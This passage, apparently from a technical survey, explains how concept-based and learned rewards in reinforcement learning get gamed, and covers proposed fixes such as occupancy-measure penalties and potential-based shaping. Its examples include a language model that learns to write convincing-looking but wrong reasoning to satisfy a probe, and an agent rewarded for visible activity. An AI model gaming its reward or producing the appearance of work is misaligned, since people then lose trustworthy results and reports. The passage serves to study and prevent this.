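The best policy is to always move. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the agent spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 points in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

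The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the agent has completed the long wait and the 100 points are one step away. With the value of the common state set to zero, the figures are as follows:

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward at β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

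The policy that maximises the proxy in the last column is the worst policy under the true reward. Under this proxy, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal receives 1.94 at every step, while an agent that keeps moving averages only 1.00 because it spends most of its time waiting. This happens even though the proxy still gives the terminal goal about fifty times as much reward as the instrumental goal.

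For these values of M and ε, the change occurs at β ≈ 0.0203. Below that, maximising the proxy still produces the policy with the highest true reward. Just above it, the true average reward drops from 0.97 to −1. At this point the proxy reward for the instrumental goal is about 0.99, compared with nearly 100 for the terminal goal. A designer who gradually increased the weight of a concept would see no decline in the true reward of the proxy-maximising policy before it collapsed.

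Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this result within the example. Suppose the degree of conflation is always at least some fixed amount β*, however small. Then if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof assumes that M > 9/β*² and ε < β*/3. For β* = 0.03, this requires M to exceed 10,000, but the calculation above shows that 100 can be enough.

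#### How preference learning produces the mistake

A designer may introduce conflation by rewarding progress towards a goal. Theorem 2 shows how it can also enter a reward that a model learns from people's choices. In the usual method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the model is trained on the assumption that the person prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where each clip ends. For example, someone may prefer a clip that ends with a robot about to complete its task, although the robot hasn't achieved anything yet.

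Take the simplest comparison, in which both clips start from the same state and last one step. One leads to state s and the other to state s′. The reward of the starting state is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the person prefers the first clip with probability

σ(V(s) − V(s′))

where σ is again the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model, however, explains the choice as σ(r̂(s) − r̂(s′)). It can match the person's choices only by making the difference between the learned rewards equal to the difference between the values. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, and there is unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. This is complete conflation, with β = 1. Theorem 3 applies it to the three-state example, where it leads to the worst policy whenever M exceeds a threshold of about 1.01 (for ε =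 0.01). Longer clips would produce a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues expect to cause the same failure.

The person in this argument understands the environment and correctly judges which clip is more promising. The error comes entirely from the model's assumption about what the choice means, so more careful annotators would not solve the problem unless they also learned to ignore what was likely to happen after the clip.

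In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave their annotators an instruction of this kind, telling them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. The reward models were trained on the annotators' comparisons of these clips, which lasted about 1.7 seconds. Even so, Marklund and colleagues take one of their main illustrations from this study. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but the agent trained on the learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because the reward model rewarded that promising position.

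Theorem 2 may not explain why the reward model made this mistake. In most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, a program rather than a person compared the clips, using the game's true reward and not taking the future into account. The model may have rewarded reaching the top of the ladder in those experiments for another reason. A comparison shows only which of two whole clips is better, so the model has to infer which moment earned the points, and it may give some of the credit to the moments just before. Montezuma's Revenge is therefore better evidence of what happens when a reward model overvalues a means than of how human preferences lead it to do so.

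#### When the theorem is likely to matter

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make their example so sensitive. First, the agent can rarely return to states with high reward. Second, it can often return to some states that have high value but a true reward well below average. Montezuma's Revenge has both properties, since completing the level ends the game, while the agent can stand on the ladder indefinitely.

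They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. In one form of treatment, a patient faces a trigger, such as dirty hands, and resists the compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the program gets a reward each time a patient resists for a minute, it could get more reward by repeating that exercise forever than by helping the patient recover, because a patient who recovers stops coming.

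By contrast, Connect 4 mostly lacks the second property. The concept rewards described in the previous section gave an agent one point for three in a row, which is also a means to an end. But each token fills a space on a small board, so the agent can collect only a few of these points before the game ends, and a win is worth ten points.

Marklund and colleagues emphasise that Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They also consider their definition of conflation too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The two properties are therefore a reasonable guide to where rewarding a means is dangerous, but nobody has proved that environments with these properties are always this sensitive.

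### A concept that helps only in some contexts

A concept may increase return in one situation and reduce it in another. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player runs through a maze with ghosts that are normally dangerous but sometimes become vulnerable, and then the player can eat them for points. As Delfosse and colleagues note, an agent needs to know a ghost's colour to tell which kind it is. If Z stands for whether the ghost is vulnerable, then the concept "close to a ghost" fits into this diagram:

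Z → close to a ghost → return, where Z also determines whether the second arrow is positive or negative

The first arrow exists because good players approach ghosts mainly when they are vulnerable. Suppose an encounter with a vulnerable ghost gains 2 points on average, an encounter with a dangerous one loses 3, and 80% of an expert's encounters are with vulnerable ghosts. In the expert's records, the average gain is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point per encounter. An agent rewarded for being close to any ghost will also seek out the dangerous ones. If ghosts are vulnerable only 20% of the time and the agent approaches them regardless, it averages 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2 points per encounter.

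Closeness to a ghost did cause the expert's gains, but a designer who confirmed this by studying expert play would still choose a harmful reward. More skilled experts have fewer of the encounters that would reveal the problem. Rewarding "close to a vulnerable ghost" would avoid it, but the designer has to know that the ghost's vulnerability matters.

The relationship between a concept and return can also change with the level of the concept itself. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. In their example, wind speed has one relationship with height near the ground and another above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Measurements from below that layer may describe the relationship there perfectly and still be wrong higher up. A concept reward can easily create this situation because it encourages the agent to push a score beyond anything in the data. A tutor's encouragement may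 help students when it comes twice in a lesson, but the records would contain little evidence of what happens when it comes after every sentence.

### A detector whose meaning has drifted

So far, the detector has measured what its name suggests. Some systems continue to train their detectors while the agent learns, and the meaning of a concept can then change:

reward → detector → concept score

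Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026, *GRAIL*) observed this in a system that learns what spatial concepts such as "left of the ladder" mean in a particular game. The system starts from an agent that follows logical rules, for example "if the player is left of a ladder, go right". For each concept, a small neural network takes the player's position relative to an object and produces a truth value between 0 and 1. Because this value affects the agent's actions, training can increase the agent's reward by changing the network, and with it the meaning of the concept.

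With the reward alone, GRAIL could learn "left" and "right" the wrong way round. It therefore also uses a language model to write a general definition of each concept as a short piece of code. During training, GRAIL compares the neural network with this definition on a grid of 49 × 49 relative positions and adds a penalty for disagreement, weighted by a coefficient.

The concepts need some freedom to change. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same floor as the ladder, which a general definition doesn't include. In a simplified version of the game without enemies, agents with different kinds of concepts achieved the following average scores:

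| Source of the concepts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Written by human experts | 3,683 |
| Fixed definitions from a language model | 910 or 1,112, depending on the model |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 |
| Learned from reward with the penalty (GRAIL) | 3,540 or 3,625, depending on the model |

Shindo and colleagues found that performance improved as the learned concepts moved away from the language model's definitions, so this drift is not in itself a sign of trouble.

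However, some concepts acquired the wrong meaning. "On ladder" became biased towards the top platform, even when the system evaluated it for lower ladders. Shindo and colleagues think this is probably because reaching the top earned a disproportionately high reward. "Left of ladder" sometimes responded to positions beside an unrelated ladder on another floor. Such errors typically occurred when the coefficient was too low. The agents still achieved reasonable returns, so the problem would not have shown in their scores. Shindo and colleagues found it by inspecting maps of where each concept was active. They present individual cases and don't report how common such errors are.

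GRAIL uses these concepts to choose actions, not to calculate rewards, but the drift would matter at least as much in a concept reward. If a designer added a bonus for "on ladder" to encourage climbing, the drifted detector would cause the agent to earn much of that bonus near the top, where it needs it least. On the bottom floor, the agent might get little or nothing for stepping onto the right ladder.

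One way to limit drift is to stop training the detector. The hallucination probes in the previous section read a frozen copy of the model for a similar reason. GRAIL freezes its concepts after learning them in the simplified game, before the agent trains in the full one, so the full game's many small rewards, such as points for defeating enemies, can't change them. But a concept that has already drifted towards the top platform keeps that meaning for the rest of training.

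## How the correlation breaks when the policy or the environment changes

A concept can stop predicting return even if its meaning stays the same. Designers measure the correlation between the concept and return in one set of situations, and the agent then acts in another. This change in the states, actions or texts that occur is called *distribution shift*. It can happen because the environment changes, as when a tutoring program moves to a new school, or because the agent's policy changes as it learns.

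### Changes from outside

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction between an agent and its environment into five parts, any of which can change. The algebra tutor from the previous section could encounter all five:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The states in which episodes begin | At a new school, 90% of the students have prior knowledge instead of 50% |
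| What the agent observes | Students type instead of speaking, and the detector misses informal ways of saying "I understand" |
| How the system carries out the agent's policy | A filter blocks some of the messages that the program chooses |
| How the environment responds | Students take the test after the summer holiday and forget more |
| How the reward arises | The school switches to a test with word problems |

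Any of these changes may happen between training and deployment, while the agent is already at work, or at both times.

A change in the students alone can weaken the correlation. In the original records, the pass rate was 40 percentage points higher among students who said "I understand" than among the others. If the same human tutors moved to the new school and everybody otherwise behaved as before, the pass rates would be 79% and 55%, a gap of only 24 points.

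A concept that still predicts success after one kind of change may not after another. In the published benchmarks that Wibowo and colleagues examined and in their own grid-world experiments, the ranking of learning methods depended on what had changed, and no method was best throughout. None of the studies they selected tested a change in observations or in how the system carries out the policy. Similarly, a designer who confirms that "I understand" still predicts success at a new school doesn't know whether it would on a different test.

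The taxonomy doesn't count ordinary learning as a source of shift. An agent that improves its policy reaches new states even though the environment hasn't changed. For concept rewards, this case matters at least as much as the other five, because it happens in every training run and isn't random. Whether a new school suits the concept is a matter of chance, but training steers the agent towards situations with a high concept score, including those where the score is high for the wrong reason.

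### Changes that the agent causes

The tutoring program raised its reward by skipping practice exercises and asking "That makes sense, doesn't it?" instead. Suppose that 95% of students agree when prompted, whether or not they have prior knowledge, and that skipping the exercises lowers the pass rate by 10 percentage points in both groups. The correlation then disappears as the program prompts more students:

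| Share of students prompted | Share who say "I understand" | Pass rate if they say it | Pass rate if they don't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Half | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| All | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Once the program prompts everyone, students with and without prior knowledge make the statement equally often, so the statement no longer helps predict who will pass. The program still receives 0.4 points each time.

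Rechecking the correlation during training would help only partly. A designer who rechecked it halfway through training would find a gap of 0.19 and might keep the concept at a lower weight. But that gap comes from the students the program hasn't prompted yet, and the lower weight would still reward the program for prompting them.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

Tien and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this failure in rewards learned from preferences. They used three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its fingertip to a target. Feeding is the spoon task from the first section. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

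For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, which gave them behaviour of very different quality. From 324 trajectories they formed all 52,326 possible pairs, and the true reward determined which trajectory in each pair was better. A small neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and a new agent then trained on the learned reward for a million steps. The results for the agents are averages over three runs:

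| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success of the agent trained on it | Success of an agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The comparisons contained no mistakes, so human error cannot explain these failures. Poor optimisation cannot explain them either, because in all three tasks the unsuccessful agent scored higher on the learned reward than the agent trained on the true reward did. The test pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training pairs, and this mixture contained few examples of the agents' later behaviour.

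#### How the errors arose

The robot that moved the spoon behind the person's head had learned a reward based on signed distance. Let x be the spoon's distance past the mouth in centimeters, negative in front of the face. A correct reward for distance is −|x|, which is highest at the mouth, but the learned reward behaved more like x. The two formulas agree in front of the face, where a spoon 10 cm from the mouth scores −10 under both. At 10 cm behind the mouth, −|x| is still −10, but x is +10. The training data contained few positions behind the mouth, so both formulas fit it about equally well.

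In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. But speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the network gave it a small positive weight. The agent spun much faster than the arm ever had in the data, so even this small weight earned it more reward from the network than reaching the target could. The same network correctly ranked an arm that folded without spinning below one that reached the target.

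The scratching robot made the signed-distance error too. It had also learned to value the movement of two of its joints, and it turned the last section of its arm in a circle near the itch.

#### What removing features could fix

In Reacher, inputs such as joint angles and speeds don't affect the true reward. Tien and colleagues call these *distractor features*. Removing all of them greatly improved the agent's performance, which fell almost linearly with the number left in. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the robot had misused the distance between spoon and mouth, which does affect the true reward. Keeping only causal concepts would therefore have prevented the spinning arm in Reacher but not the spoon behind the head in Feeding.

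Itch Scratching failed even without distractors. A successful scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, to have moved far enough since the last contact, and not to press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to detect this but did not learn to combine them. Adding a single input for "the robot has just scratched the itch" raised performance sharply. This supports using concepts, provided the concept is part of what the designer wants.

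Leaving out a relevant feature was also harmful. In one version of Feeding, the reward model could not observe the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had full information. An agent that couldn't observe the food but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than from the policy's missing information.

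#### Why more accuracy did not help

A larger reward model can make the problem worse. The researchers compared learned and true rewards using EPIC, a measure that is 0 when two reward functions are equivalent on a chosen set of states and grows as they diverge. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that agents reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

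More comparisons helped in some tasks. Success in Feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set, but success in Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3%. In HalfCheetah, an easier running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was higher for the wrong policy only with the smallest set of comparisons.

These experiments use artificial preferences and few runs, so the exact success rates matter less than the pattern. In each of the three main tasks, a reward that correctly ranked over 90% of unseen pairs led to much worse behaviour than the true reward.

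### Defining a proxy by its reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use this pattern to define reward hacking. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The tutoring program meets both parts of the definition of hacking. Under the human tutors, 37.5% of students both said "I understand" and passed. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 27.5%. Dividing the difference of 0.10 by the product of the standard deviations of the statement and the pass (both about 0.50) gives r ≈ 0.40. The program then lowers the pass rate from 55% to 45%, which counts as hacking. A program that raised it to 56% would not count as hacking, even if better teaching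 could have raised it to 70%.

One of the paper's test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true reward is low total commuting time, and the proxy is high average speed. The two are correlated when the self-driving cars behave roughly like human drivers. An agent trained on average speed parks its cars on the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the people behind the parked cars wait indefinitely.

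#### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To limit such behaviour, the designer needs to measure how far the new policy has departed from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use the *occupancy measure* μ(s, a), the share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps weighted less according to the discount factor and all shares adding up to 1. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) times the reward for each state-action pair, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function, including one that nobody has written down.

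The *chi-squared divergence* compares two occupancy measures:

χ² = average of (μ_new / μ_reference − 1)

where the average is over the states and actions that the new policy visits. It is zero if the two measures are equal, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does something that was rare before. If the new policy does something that the reference policy never did, χ² is infinite.

Take the statement "I understand" by itself. Its share rises from 0.50 to 0.95, and the share of students who don't make it falls from 0.50 to 0.05, so

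χ² = 0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 − 1 = 0.81

#### The bound and the penalty

Let ΔP be the change in proxy return and ΔT the change in true return when the new policy replaces the reference policy. Let σₚ and σₜ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The main theorem states that

ΔT / σₜ ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP / σₚ − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

If the right-hand side is above zero, the true return must have improved. The theorem doesn't promise that any policy will achieve this. It does suggest a training objective, which is to maximise

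proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σₚ√(1 − r²)

A weak correlation requires a large penalty. At r = 0.40, the weight λ is about 0.92σₚ, nearly as large as it would be with no correlation. At r = 0.90, it is about 0.44σₚ.

The result depends on what the comparison covers. For the tutoring program, ΔP/σₚ is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. If the comparison covers both the statement and the test result, χ² is about 1.68 and the penalty is 1.19, so the program does better by keeping to the human tutors' policy. If it covers only the statement, χ² is 0.81 and the penalty is 0.82, so prompting everyone still appears worthwhile. The theorem assumes that the states include whatever the true reward depends on. The test takes place weeks later, so in practice the designers would need to include something they can observe sooner, such as how many exercises each student completed.

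#### Why not penalise unusual actions?

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty. It uses the *KL divergence*, another measure of the difference between two distributions, to limit how far the model's next-word probabilities move from those of the original model. This penalises differences in individual actions, but small differences can add up over many actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment whose proxy emphasises the cost of insulin, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on occupancy measures applies directly to the change in glucose levels. For a language model that writes a single response to a prompt, the two approaches are equivalent.

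The chi-squared penalty also grows faster than the KL penalty for unusual behaviour. It increases exponentially with the logarithm of μ_new/μ_reference, while the KL penalty increases about linearly.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. Besides traffic and glucose control, these were a pandemic simulation whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, a language model with a small reward model as its proxy and a larger one as its true reward, and a robot that waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better):

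| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

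Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking, and the chi-squared penalty prevented it each time. But these results use the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward in each environment, and a designer would not normally have the true reward. The improvement can also be small. In the pandemic simulation, an agent trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65, so the penalized agent missed most of the possible gain.

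An agent can also learn to exploit the penalty itself. Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in large environments, so the researchers trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Tien and colleagues had earlier tried a KL penalty that also relied on a discriminator, and their agent performed even worse with it because it exploited errors in the penalty as well. Their reference data also included a lot of random behaviour, so staying close to it was probably less useful than staying close to a competent policy.

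### Training against the worst possible reward

The chi-squared objective still maximises one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with that proxy under the reference policy. They train the policy to maximise its lowest return across all these functions.

This sounds as if it would require a search over infinitely many rewards, but the worst case has a formula. If P is the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the agent should maximise

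rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Dividing the objective by r makes it easier to compare with the earlier one. The weight of the penalty becomes √(1 − r²)/r, or about 2.29 at r = 0.40, instead of 0.92, but the penalty now applies to χ² − P² instead of χ². In the tutoring example, χ² is 1.68, and P² is 0.81, equal to the divergence from the statement alone. The agent is therefore penalized only for the changes that its higher concept score doesn't account for.

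The new formula from Liu and colleagues also gives a tighter guarantee. For the program that prompts every student, it ensures that the pass rate will fall by no more than about 24 percentage points, compared with about 35 under the theorem in *Correlated Proxies*. The actual fall in the example is 10 points.

The researchers tested their method in the same five environments. Its policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's policies, but their true rewards were only competitive. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the researchers also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels. The new policies' returns were higher on average and varied less across a wide range of levels. The method therefore mainly protects against an unlucky choice of proxy.

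Part of the improvement came from the discriminator. The original method updated it only a few times per round of training, so it often failed to detect when the agent entered states that the reference policy never visited. When Liu and colleagues trained it for longer with the original objective, the agent spent much less time in such states and its worst-case return improved.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. A concept reward has the same form, so a designer can use this version to find the concept weights under which the current policy would do worst. This version had the best worst-case results when its assumption was correct. When the true reward included features missing from the known features, such as the political damage from lockdowns, its advantage shrank, while the more general version lost little.

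Neither method provides a good way to choose r. Designers can't calculate the correlation without some measurements of the true reward, and Liu and colleagues chose values between 0.3 and 0.9 by trying several in each environment. They also had to exclude trajectories containing states the reference policy never visits from the worst-case figures, because the reward in those states could be arbitrarily low. They report separately how often each policy entered such states.

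### Recent failures

Researchers have since reported similar failures with signals from inside neural networks and with rewards for visible effort. The evidence varies considerably in strength.

#### A probe for correct answers

In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles. The model gets three or four numbers and has to combine them, using each exactly once, to reach a target. They trained the model using a simple program that checks every answer as the reward, then built a probe that predicts from the model's activations at the end of its reasoning whether the answer will be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the probe ranked the correct one higher about 98% of the time.

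Using the probe to pick one of the model's 16 answers to each puzzle raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model to maximise the probe's score, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Nothing looked seriously wrong for about the first 30 steps. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, the score and accuracy diverged almost immediately.

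The model had learned to write text that looked like careful reasoning. The researchers measured this by counting how many of seven kinds of stock expression, such as "step by step" or "this works", appeared in each answer. In the model trained with the checking program, the count averaged 2.0 and correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second run, the count averaged 4.3, every answer contained at least three of the seven kinds, and the correlation was 0.03. For one puzzle with a target of 25, the model offered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84. As with the tutoring program, the signal stopped being informative because the agent produced it every time.

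When the probe chose between finished answers, the model could not adapt to it. Multiplying the probe's score by the checking program's result also prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then score at most 0.1. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the checking program alone, but the difference was not statistically significant in the more cautious analysis.

The hallucination probes of Prasad and colleagues, by contrast, led to fewer false claims, perhaps partly because they read a frozen copy of the original model. Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced their copy with the latest version of the model in every round, and their KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. They tested the probe as a reward only on this small model, with one type of puzzle and one run from each starting point. A probe on a model three times the size was nearly as accurate, but they didn't train that model to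 maximise the probe's score.

#### Features inside a robot's policy

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), an abstract from the ICML machine learning conference, describes a similar problem in a robot. The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to Octo-Base, a neural network that controls robots, found features associated with success in a small pilot, and built a reward from them. They had the network generate several short sequences of actions and chose the one with the highest feature reward. They did not train the robot on this reward.

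The procedure found sequences with much higher feature reward than random choice did, but the robot completed its task in only one of four simulated episodes. It also succeeded once when the researchers chose sequences at random or used random features. The unmodified network succeeded in all four episodes, and the researchers' sampling procedure succeeded in three without the feature reward.

Nobody retrained the network, but each choice determined the state from which the robot continued, so repeated selection could still change where it ended up. The comparison with random choice suggests that the features didn't help, rather than that they were especially harmful. Even that conclusion is tentative, because with only four episodes the difference between one success and three could easily be luck.

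#### Points for looking busy

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter language model on about 280 real software bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from public software projects. At first, the model got a reward only if its changes passed the project's tests. It almost never succeeded, and within about 30 steps its outputs had shrunk to roughly four tokens (words or pieces of words).

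Later versions added points for signs of activity, such as editing files, running tests and producing a list of changes. These points gave the model something to learn from even when every attempt at a bug had failed. Together with other changes to the training method, they kept the final run stable for 146 steps. Verma concludes that the reward had taught the model to look busy, since only about 5% of attempts passed any test and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs.

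The figures support only part of that conclusion. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end. If the model had learned to collect more points for activity, the average should have risen unless the model lost points elsewhere. The run shows that rewarding activity was not enough to produce repairs, but it isn't a clear case of the proxy rising while the true reward fell. Verma also names other likely causes, including the small number of bugs and the model's limited ability, which could have prevented progress even with better-chosen concepts.

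## How the form of the shaping reward limits the damage

Verma's reward for editing files and running tests, like most of the concept rewards so far, gave the agent points whenever a detector found the concept. Potential-based shaping, the classic fix from the first section, instead rewards the agent only for changes in a score assigned to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this form of shaping never changes which policy is best, whatever the score measures, so a spurious concept can still slow learning but can't make bad behaviour optimal.

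### Why the shaping rewards cancel

The score of a state s is its *potential*, Φ(s). When the agent moves from s to s′, potential-based shaping adds the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of three steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and last states cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount without changing their ranking. The bicycle-riding agent from the first section could not have gained from riding in circles, because it would have lost as much shaping reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it.

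The same argument works from any point in an episode. Shaping changes the Q-value of every action in state s by −Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, reproduce the proof. It starts from the Bellman equation, according to which the best policy's Q-value is the expected reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action:

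Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that trains on R + F, and Q − Φ is its solution.

The proof requires the potential to depend only on the state. If it also depended on the action, the shift could differ between actions and change their ranking. For a concept, the state must therefore include whatever the detector reads. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) adds that when episodes have a finite length, every terminal state must have a potential of zero. The potential can still change during training, so a designer can keep improving it.

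### The tutoring program with a potential

In the tutoring example, let C be 0 until a student says "I understand" and 1 afterwards, and set Φ = 0.4C with no discounting. The program now gains 0.4 when the student makes the statement. When the test result arrives and the episode ends, the potential drops to zero and the program loses the 0.4.

| Average per student | Human tutors' policy | Prompting for agreement |
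|---|---|---|
| Reward for passing the test | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Gain when students say "I understand" | +0.20 | +0.38 |
| Loss at the end of the episode | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With the direct concept reward, prompting had a higher total than the human tutors' policy, 0.83 to 0.75. With this form of the shaping reward, the human tutors' policy has the higher total, by exactly the difference in pass rate.

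The protection depends on removing the potential at the end of the episode, a step a programmer could easily leave out. If the last state kept its potential, that potential would still be 0.4 for students who had made the statement, and the totals would return to 0.75 and 0.83.

The designers also need a task reward. Without the test results, both totals in the table would be zero, and training would not favor either policy. Likewise, designers can't simply turn a concept bottleneck reward model into a potential, because with no separate task reward, every policy would have the same return for a given starting state.

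### A first guess about value

A potential affects learning in much the same way as a first guess about how good each state is. Zhang and colleagues also reproduce a proof of this, based on a 2003 result by Wiewiora. The proof compares two agents that use Q-learning, which repeatedly adjusts estimated Q-values in response to experience. One agent receives the shaping reward, while the other starts with Q-values that are higher than the first agent's by Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their Q-values differ by exactly Φ(s) after every update.

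The tutoring program would therefore begin with an estimate that favours students who have said "I understand". It would probably try prompting students to say it early in training, and the test results would gradually correct the estimate. If the designers stopped training after a few dozen students, the program might still be prompting. The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may not reach in the time available.

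The ideal first guess is the best policy's value function. With Φ equal to this value, the shaped reward averages zero for the best action and less than zero for any worse one, so the agent can identify the best action without looking further ahead. Marklund and colleagues showed with their three-state example that value is dangerous as a direct reward. If the values in that example were used as potentials instead, the agent would gain 97.06 on reaching the instrumental goal and 1.97 on moving to the terminal goal, then lose 99.03 on returning to the common state. Staying at the instrumental goal would earn no shaping reward, only the true reward of −1 per step.

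This suggests a use for reward models that have learned value by mistake. Müller and Kudenko give a small vision-language model pairs of images from a robot's environment and ask it which image is closer to the goal. They then train a network on the answers, as an earlier method did. That method used the network's score directly as the reward, but Müller and Kudenko convert the score into a potential, arguing that wrong answers then slow training without changing the best policy. A network that had learned how promising each state is would be a poor reward but close to an ideal potential.

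Because training is finite, the design also keeps the potential below 0.9. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the last step always earns at least 0.1. If the potential just before the goal were 5, the last step would earn 1 − 5 = −4. The best policy would be the same, but an agent early in training might learn to avoid the goal.

### Robots that stop short of the goal

Two robotics studies compared potential-based shaping with direct rewards for progress. In the first, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o divide each task into subtasks and write a program that measures progress from the simulation state. Their full method uses progress as a potential and adds a bonus for success. On most tasks, it learned faster and succeeded more often than earlier methods that use language models to plan or to write rewards.

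They then gave the robot the progress score itself as its reward at each step. Its success rate rose at first and later fell, while its reward per episode kept rising. In a 500-step episode, the length they used for one of their learning algorithms, a robot that holds an object at 90% progress for 400 steps collects 360 points without completing the task. With potential-based shaping, holding the object there earns nothing. The results come from five runs per task. The direct reward used the same measure of progress as the full method, so the form of the reward probably caused the difference.

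*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in real robots. Its reward model learned to estimate progress from about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people doing everyday tasks, and it adapts to a new task from one demonstration. The full system uses this estimate as a potential for shaping. In an ablation on three real-world tasks, removing the potential-based shaping lowered the average success rate from 85.0% to 41.3%. Without it, the robots learned to reach "good enough" states and stop there.

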